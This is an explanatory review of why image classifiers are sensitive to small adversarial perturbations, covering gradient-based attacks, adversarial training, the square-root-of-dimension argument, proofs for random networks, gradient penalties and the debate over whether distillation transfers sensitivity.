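# Why standard neural networks are sensitive to small input changes, and whether distillation passes the sensitivity on

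## The basics of input gradients, small perturbations and distillation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. The best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in the photograph up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. They tested it on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. According to the paper's captions, GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern of changes does not look like a gibbon either, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when shown it alone.

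GoogLeNet had gone through standard training, which lowers the average loss on unmodified examples and includes no protection against changes of this kind. Other classifiers trained that way fail in the same manner, and researchers still disagree about why. They also disagree about what happens in distillation, where a second network learns by imitating the first. Both debates involve a few quantities, most of which come from a single derivative.

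### The gradient with respect to the input

A classifier turns an input $x$ into a probability for each class. The loss, $L$, measures how badly those probabilities fit the right label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right class, so it is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The loss depends on both the network's weights $\theta$ and the input $x$, and one can differentiate it with respect to either.

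During training, the program holds the pictures fixed, computes $\nabla_\theta L$, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the picture's pixel values, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives through a layered network, computes both gradients quickly, so anyone with a copy of a network can get its input gradient at any picture.

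The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every network output with respect to every input value. The input gradient is a weighted sum of its rows. The difference between the two matters for distillation, because the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, but it hardly matters for a single attack.

### The first-order rule

Write $g$ for the input gradient and add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the picture. To first order,

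$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Now let an attacker choose any $\delta$ within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under a given norm. Suppose first that the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately (the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$). The attacker can then raise each pixel value whose derivative is positive and lower each one whose derivative is negative, always by the full $\varepsilon$. Each pixel value adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, so the total rise is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

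The best perturbation depends on the norm used to limit its size. If the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the straight-line length of $\delta$ (the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$), the best $\delta$ points along the gradient, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the best $\delta$ changes only the most sensitive pixel value.

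Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, put the three cases into one statement:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big] \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm of whichever norm sets the budget. In words, the dual norm of the gradient is the largest first-order rise in the loss that any perturbation of size one can cause. For an $\ell_p$ budget it is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, which gives the sum of absolute values for $\ell_\infty$, the length for $\ell_2$ and the largest entry for $\ell_1$.

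An example with numbers shows how much the choice of signs matters. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, three for each pixel. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that every derivative has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and that $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031. An aligned perturbation, with every sign matching the sign of its derivative, raises the loss by

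$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

Now keep the size of every change and pick the signs by coin toss. Each pixel value still shifts the loss by about 0.00031, but up as often as down, so the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero and has a typical size (a standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017 .$$

The ratio between the two is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Both perturbations move every pixel value by exactly the same amount.

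Raising a cross-entropy loss by 0.96 multiplies the probability of the right class by $e^{-0.96}$, about 0.38, so a network that gave the right class 0.90 would now give it about 0.34. If most of the rest went to one other class, the predicted label would change. A typical random perturbation leaves the probability of the right class between 0.88 and 0.92. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite camera noise and still misclassify it when the noise is replaced by a far fainter pattern computed from the network's gradient.

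The rule is exact only for infinitely small changes, so at 8/255 the higher-order terms could in principle dominate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms closely tracked vulnerability across the networks they trained, and that the first-order term seemed to outweigh the others in practice. The rule is therefore a decent guide to how much damage an attack can do, though an attacker has to do more than take a single gradient step to cause the most damage.

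### Attacks, and what robust accuracy measures

The panda came from the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, which applies the $\ell_\infty$ recipe directly:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient computation and one step. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, it gives exactly the worst perturbation possible within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of those attacked with a budget of 0.25. A budget this large changes the images visibly, but people can still read the digits easily. A deeper network called a maxout network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% under the same attack.

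A deep network is not linear, however, so the gradient changes along the way and a single long step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the one-step method as built for speed and never meant to find the smallest perturbation that works. The usual refinement takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the running total so that it never leaves the budget:

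$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big).$$

Researchers often call this projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though it increases the loss here. Both attacks also have a targeted version, which lowers the loss on a wrong label the attacker chooses. All of these are white-box attacks, meaning they need the network's gradients, unlike black-box attacks, which need only its outputs.

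Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so every published value is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a sensitive network look robust. The figure is most misleading for defences that leave the network sensitive but make its gradients useless to the attacker. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite 2018 work by Athalye and others, who approximated the missing gradients and broke the then-current defences of this kind.

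To limit the problem, researchers settled on AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune. *RobustBench* explains that its public leaderboard adopted AutoAttack because it had improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications. AutoAttack still sometimes overstates robustness. On RobustBench, a network with a component called MeanSparse added keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a further attack adapted to that component. A defence from 2020 drops from 18.50% to 7.40% under a more thorough search for adversarial inputs.

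### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If standard training never penalises a network for its behaviour just beside the training pictures, the natural remedy is to add the penalty. Adversarial training does so by attacking the network while it learns, and training it on the results. As an optimisation problem, it has one search nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

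The inner search looks for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. In practice, a few gradient steps approximate the inner maximum. Once the weights change, the old perturbations may no longer increase the loss most, so the program computes new ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early version that gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss after a one-step attack. Their maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained control networks on random noise. Adding or subtracting the full $\varepsilon$ at random for each pixel value left the error at 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly from within the budget left it at 90.4%. This is expected given the factor of 55, because random noise almost never matches the harmful combination of signs and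 so gives the network almost nothing to learn from.

The first-order rule also connects to adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for small perturbation budgets $\varepsilon$, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of $\varepsilon/2$ times the dual norm of the input gradient. On this reading, adversarial training works, at least at small $\varepsilon$, by shrinking the derivatives that the attacker would otherwise add up.

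### How robust current classifiers are

The table gives accuracies for three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), who confirmed them on a random sample of 1,000 validation images. Each budget limits how much each pixel value can change.

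| Dataset and budget | Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
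| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101, adversarial | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarial | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

The standard network in the first row classifies nearly 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack. Such networks also fail at smaller budgets. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports four standard CIFAR-10 networks, with clean accuracies from 83% to 94%, whose accuracy falls to between 0.02% and 1.59% at a budget of 0.25, apparently in the Euclidean norm. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, about seven times that budget.

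Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2018, but the best CIFAR-10 network needed 300 million extra synthetic images and still fails on about a quarter of the test set under attack. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress there also seems to have stalled.

Robust networks are also usually less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same or a closely related architecture. At the budgets in the table, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average relies partly on related architectures because many of the exact ones have no published standard accuracy, but the gap is similar (7.9 points) when only exact matches are counted.

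High robust accuracy also does not mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to set it against another classifier, each classifier predicted individual choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. Robust accuracy describes a network's behaviour only inside a small box around each test image.

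### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. People mostly use it to get a small network that needs less compute and performs nearly as well as a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the usual form of the method in 2015.

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, $z_i$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and distillation adds a temperature $T$ to it:

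$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. For example, a teacher might assign a photograph of a horse logits of 6 for horse, 3 for deer and 0 for lorry. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, hardly different from a plain label. At $T=4$ they become 59%, 28% and 13%, and the ordering among the wrong answers is easy to see.

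With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{distil}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q(1)\big) + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(T)\,\|\,q(T)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with the label. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms, and some experiments set it to 1, which removes the label term. Raising the temperature $T$ shrinks the second term's gradients by roughly $1/T^2$. The factor $T^2$ offsets this, so that changing $T$ does not also change the balance.

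Soft probabilities give the student information about the wrong answers that a label leaves out. The label "horse" treats deer and lorry as equally wrong, while the teacher's output for a particular picture of a horse gives deer a much higher probability than lorry. The proportions might differ for a horse photographed beside a road. With ten classes, the teacher's output for each picture contains nine independent numbers, whereas the label gives only one choice out of ten. Those numbers describe the teacher's function, including its mistakes, so a student that fits them well could learn more of that function than the task requires.

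### The two disputes

The first dispute is about where the sensitivity comes from. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the near-linear behaviour of networks, in which many small derivatives add up. Others hold that the data contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on normal images but that a small perturbation can reverse, and that training rewards networks for using them. A third group blames training for settling on a fragile solution when more robust ones would also fit the data. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, makes the narrower suggestion that part of the sensitivity comes from the final layer, and reports that a classifier which compares distances to class averages is more robust than one which uses the usual weighted sums, though it discriminates less well between classes. The first-order rule doesn't show which explanation is right, because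 it estimates the damage from a given gradient but doesn't explain why standard training produces such a large one.

The second dispute is about whether a student inherits its teacher's sensitivity through imitation. One side expects a student that closely copies its teacher's outputs to copy its weak spots too, and to gain some resistance if the teacher is robust. The other side points out that the loss above compares outputs at the training pictures but has no term for the derivatives there, so a student can match its teacher at every training picture and still have different input gradients.

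Testing whether distillation passes on sensitivity requires a control, because independently trained networks already share many adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary maxout network misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples made against their adversarially trained one, although neither had learned from the other. A student's errors on its teacher's adversarial examples therefore prove little without a comparison to an independent student, a network with the same architecture trained on labels alone.

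## The view that many small derivatives add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail on adversarial examples because they are too linear, and that a single weighted sum is enough to show the problem. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting.

Take a linear classifier that computes a score $w^\top x$ from $d$ input values. Its derivatives are simply its weights, so the worst perturbation within a budget of $\varepsilon$ per value raises the score to

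$$w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x + \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = w^\top x + \varepsilon\, m\, d ,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the number of pixels, but the shift in the score does. If $m$ stays fixed, doubling the number of input values doubles the shift. In a large enough image, changes smaller than the rounding step of an 8-bit file could therefore outweigh everything else in the picture.

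If this view is right, classifiers with no hidden layers should fail too, and they do. A softmax classifier with one weighted sum per digit misclassified 99.9% of attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Deep networks are also close to linear. The ReLU, a very common unit, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so a ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay active. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with low confidence. When they built deeper networks with enough of this nonlinearity to resist the attack, the networks fitted even their training data badly.

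### Why sensitivity grows as √d

The formula above overstates the growth, because $m$ does not stay fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights get smaller as a neuron gets more inputs. Consider a single neuron connected to every input value. Standard initialization, the usual recipe for random starting weights, gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of $1/d$, which keeps the neuron's output on the same scale however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt d$, and the shift is

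$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

For normally distributed weights the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt d$, so the shift is closer to $0.80\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the attack shifts the output by about 0.7 for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values, and by about 4.9 for a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528. The larger image has 49 times as many values, but the shift is only 7 times as large.

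With pixel values between 0 and 1, the neuron's ordinary output has a typical size of at most 1. The shift caused by the attack is comparable to that output on the small image and much larger on the large image. Random pixel changes of the same size would shift the output by only about 0.016 on either image, because the larger image has more terms but smaller weights, and the two effects cancel.

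Measuring the budget in another norm doesn't change the result, provided the typical change per pixel stays the same. The growth would stop only if the derivatives shrank in proportion to $1/d$ rather than $1/\sqrt d$. Starting with weights that small wouldn't work, because the signal would fade from layer to layer and a deep network could not train.

### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at initialization, the layers between the pixels and the output make almost no difference to this effect.

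The derivative of a logit $z_k$ with respect to one input value is a sum over all the paths from that value to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any ReLU on the path is off. A weight into a neuron with $n$ inputs has variance $2/n$ in a ReLU network, and the ReLU is off half the time. Each step along a path therefore multiplies the expected square by $1/n$. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ neurons, there are $n_1 \cdots n_L$ paths from each input value, so

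$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right] = (n_1 \cdots n_L)\times\left(\frac1d\cdot\frac1{n_1}\cdots\frac1{n_L}\right) = \frac1d .$$

The hidden widths cancel, so the size of a typical derivative depends only on the number of inputs, $d$. It is $1/\sqrt d$, as for the single neuron, and the first-order damage grows as $\sqrt d$.

The proof assumes that weights have mean zero and the variance given above, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated. Standard initialization guarantees these three properties. The proof also assumes that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights, which is usually a very good approximation, and that every input value reaches the output through the same pattern of layer sizes. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, meet the last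 condition except at the edges. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around layers.

The theory also predicts that average pooling shrinks the derivatives. Average pooling replaces a block of $a$ neighbouring values by their mean, so its weights are fixed at $1/a$, whereas random weights would have a typical size of $1/\sqrt a$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each design and found that those with average pooling were more robust, at nearly the same clean accuracy. But they were less robust than the theory predicts. Training made their gradients about ten times as large as at initialization, which undid much of the gain.

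### Networks after training

Training makes the weights depend on one another, which violates the theorem's assumptions. To test whether its conclusion still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained very similar convolutional networks, with the same number of parameters, on each of the four sizes. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, as expected, since the extra pixels carry no information. The sum of the absolute derivatives on test images still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability rose with it.

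The task does not require vulnerability to grow with image size. Suppose that one input value with weight $w$ becomes four identical copies. A network could give each copy the weight $w/4$, which would change neither its output nor the attacker's gain of $\varepsilon|w|$. Standard training evidently does not find this solution, but adversarial training gets close to it. As adversarial training got stronger, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability became the same at all four sizes. Clean accuracy started to fall only when the size dependence had almost disappeared.

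The networks also became more sensitive late in training. On the 256-pixel images, with little or no adversarial training, the test error kept falling to the end, but the test cross-entropy began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 passes through the data, and the gradients and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping when the test cross-entropy was lowest gave a network that was less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

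Gradient norms on the training images fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training, while those on test images rose and scaled as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from its training points, a network tends to return to the large gradients it had at initialization. If so, the theorem would describe trained networks rather well at the points where attackers test them.

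Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, though. For a picture of class $c$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_c\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. When the network is confident and right, every $p_k$ in the sum is close to zero and so is the gradient, however steep the logits are. Networks are usually confident and right on their training images and sometimes confident and wrong on test images. The gap would therefore appear to some extent even if the logits were equally steep in both places. Comparing the Jacobians of the logits would separate the two explanations, but the published comparison covers only the gradient of the loss.

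### Proofs for random networks

The theorem about gradient sizes does not guarantee that an input near a given picture changes the decision, because even a large gradient might change direction within a short distance. For networks with random weights, a series of proofs shows that such an input exists.

Daniely and Schacham started it with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They showed that gradient descent finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks, on condition that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of that restriction for networks with one hidden layer. Their network has $k$ hidden units and computes

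$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1^\top x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k^\top x)}{\sqrt k},$$

where $\psi$ is the ReLU or a smooth function, each weight vector $w_j$ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, and each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. Only the weights are random. The input is any fixed point of length $\sqrt d$, which corresponds to input values of size about 1, and there is no data set.

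The output $f(x)$ and the length of its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ are both typically about 1. Moving a distance of order 1 along the gradient therefore changes the output by enough to flip its sign, provided that the gradient stays roughly constant on the way. It does, because a step of length 1 barely overlaps with any one unit's random direction. The step shifts a typical unit's input by only about $1/\sqrt d$, while the input itself has a size of about 1. Very few ReLUs switch on or off, so the network behaves almost linearly over the whole step, and a single step is enough to flip the sign.

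The perturbation has length of order 1 and the input has length $\sqrt d$, so the relative change is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, that is 1.8% for a 32×32 colour image and 0.26% for a 224×224 one. In simulations by Bubeck and colleagues, one gradient step flipped the output's sign in all 10,000 trials once both $d$ and $k$ exceeded 50, and the required step length changed little as both grew. They found the same for networks with up to six hidden layers, though these had to be wider.

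Later papers filled in most of the remaining cases:

- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to any fixed number of layers. They also found a limit. If the depth grows fast enough with $d$, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, and a constant function has no adversarial examples.
- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. They did not need the network to be nearly linear in every direction around the input, only along the gradient.
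- Research on this question has since moved on to convolutional networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

These proofs show that a network can be sensitive without having learned anything from data, which strongly supports the view that the cause lies in the network. But a random network doesn't classify anything, so the attack flips the sign of an arbitrary function rather than turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Training could in principle remove the near-linearity that the proofs depend on, and Bartlett and colleagues leave whether trained networks keep it as an open question.

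### Image size in real photographs

Copying pixels gives a clean but artificial experiment. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated images that the network had to classify by which of 10 image generators made them (ResynthDB).

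At each size they trained four kinds of network in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step before classification. This gave 192 networks across the three collections. They then used an iterated gradient attack to search for the smallest change that fooled each network on each image. The table gives the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The figures are in millionths, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

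| Collection | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 | 22-fold |

For VegSeed, the typical change per pixel value falls from about 6.6/255 to about 1.7/255. The direction agrees with the $\sqrt d$ rule in all three collections.

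The size of the fall matches the rule less well. A 400×400 image has 39 times as many input values as a 64×64 one, so if the output had to move equally far at both sizes, the rule would predict a 39-fold fall in the mean squared change. For the best networks, the fall is 6-fold to 22-fold. A smaller fall is partly expected, because nearly all of these networks had gone through adversarial training, which also weakened the size dependence on CIFAR-10. But the undefended networks don't consistently match the prediction either. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, their falls range from about 6.5-fold to about 130-fold, depending on the network. Larger photographs also contain real detail that smaller ones lack, so a network may rely on different cues at different sizes. The results support the claim that larger images are easier to attack, but they don't confirm the exponent.

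Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how much larger a change must be to force a particular wrong label than to cause any wrong label. At 64 pixels per side, the mean squared change, averaged over target labels, had to be about 3.5 to 3.8 times as large. At 400 pixels per side, the ratio fell to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30 but rose to 3.9 for ResynthDB. They leave open whether image size matters because of the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

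### Proofs that blame the data

Other proofs support a rival explanation, that the sensitivity comes from the high dimension of the data. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recount, Gilmer and others showed in 2018 that when two classes lie on concentric high-dimensional spheres, adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. In 2019, Shafahi and others generalized the idea to classes spread over the unit cube, which contains every possible image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

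Their proof depends on a fact about volume in high dimensions, called concentration of measure. Take any region that fills at least half of the cube. Almost every point outside the region is then very close to it, relative to the size of the cube. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to class $i$, the rest of the cube is such a region, and almost every point that the classifier assigns to class $i$ is a short step from a different label. For an image drawn from class $i$, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong outright or changes its answer within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

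$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_i$ is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, so that $U_i = 1$, the bound at $\varepsilon = 1.74$ (the length of a full 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 image) would exceed 99.999%, whatever the classifier.

Whether the bound is useful then depends on $U_i$, and real images are not spread evenly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which makes image distributions more sharply peaked as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this effect. They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and expressed its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$ for $n$ input values. For VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91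 at 96. A value of 0.80 with 3,072 inputs means that $U_i$ is at least $e^{2458}$, which puts the bound far below zero and makes it uninformative. The volumes are rough, because the calculation needed about 30,000 images per class and most of those were altered copies of a few hundred originals, but the bound is so far below zero that this hardly matters.

The failure of the bound does not prove that robust classifiers exist for real images, because the classes would also have to lie far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check. However, near-linearity explains two further observations that point to the network rather than the data. The first is that copying pixels made the CIFAR-10 networks more vulnerable, even though it adds no information to the data. The second is that one gradient step easily finds adversarial examples. Montanari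 and Wu note that the volume argument shows these examples are everywhere but does not explain why they are so easy to find this way.

### Gradient penalties as a test

If large derivatives cause the sensitivity, shrinking them directly should reduce it. The method for doing so is older than the problem. Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. It adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss:

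$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 .$$

Double backpropagation gets its name from differentiating twice, first with respect to the input to get the gradient, and then with respect to the weights to reduce that gradient.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the penalty as a defence on three sets of small images of digits and letters. Among the penalty strengths $\lambda$ that kept at least 97% of the network's original accuracy on clean images, they chose the one that worked best against attacks made on another network. In most cases clean accuracy did not drop noticeably. The penalized networks resisted adversarial examples made against other networks better than undefended networks did. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3,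 the size it had trained on, and the penalty generally did better above that. The penalized networks looked much weaker against attacks that used their own gradients. The accuracy comparisons probably overstate the protection because they relied on one-step attacks.

The same experiments show that a network with small loss gradients can still be sensitive to small input changes. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested defensive distillation, in which a network trains at a high temperature on the softened outputs of an earlier copy of itself, then runs at the normal temperature. On two of the three data sets, its loss gradients were so close to zero that the computer rounded them to zero, and the one-step attack therefore left the inputs unchanged. Adversarial examples made against other networks still fooled it at least as often as they fooled an undefended network. The distilled network's outputs had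 saturated, which made the loss gradient vanish without making the network less sensitive.

In a more demanding comparison, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties or adversarial training, each at many strengths, and tested them all against iterated attacks. The close link between gradient norm and vulnerability held for all of these training methods. The penalties also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training, including the version that takes seven gradient steps per image. This would be expected if adversarial training works by shrinking derivatives.

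The budget in that comparison was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, and the first-order rule becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows. Even at small budgets, the gradients at the test images were on average only half as large as those nearby. A penalty applied only at the training images therefore misses some of the nearby sensitivity an attacker can use, which may be why iterated adversarial training works better in practice.

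The loss of accuracy under strong derivative penalties is the hardest result to explain on this view. Mild penalties barely reduced accuracy, which fits the idea that large derivatives are left over from the random starting weights. Beyond a certain strength, though, accuracy fell quickly, when many of the remaining adversarial perturbations were still invisible to people. A strong penalty may simply make training harder, or some of the derivatives that an attacker exploits may help the network classify ordinary images.

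## The view that networks use real but fragile patterns in the data

If strong derivative penalties reduce accuracy, they may remove something the network was using. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on non-robust features, fragile patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot make out. Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so it favours a cat's ears over one of these patterns only if the ears predict "cat" better. An attacker who reverses the patterns changes the prediction.

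This view is meant to explain only part of the problem. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish between a network being sensitive to a direction and relying on it. A network might be sensitive to a direction that has nothing to do with the classes, in which case a better network could lose the sensitivity without classifying any worse. Or it might rely on that direction to classify ordinary images. They accept that both happen, and claim only that reliance is common enough that fixing a network's faults will not eliminate adversarial examples.

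### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

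$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero, but under attack its average correlation with the label turns negative.

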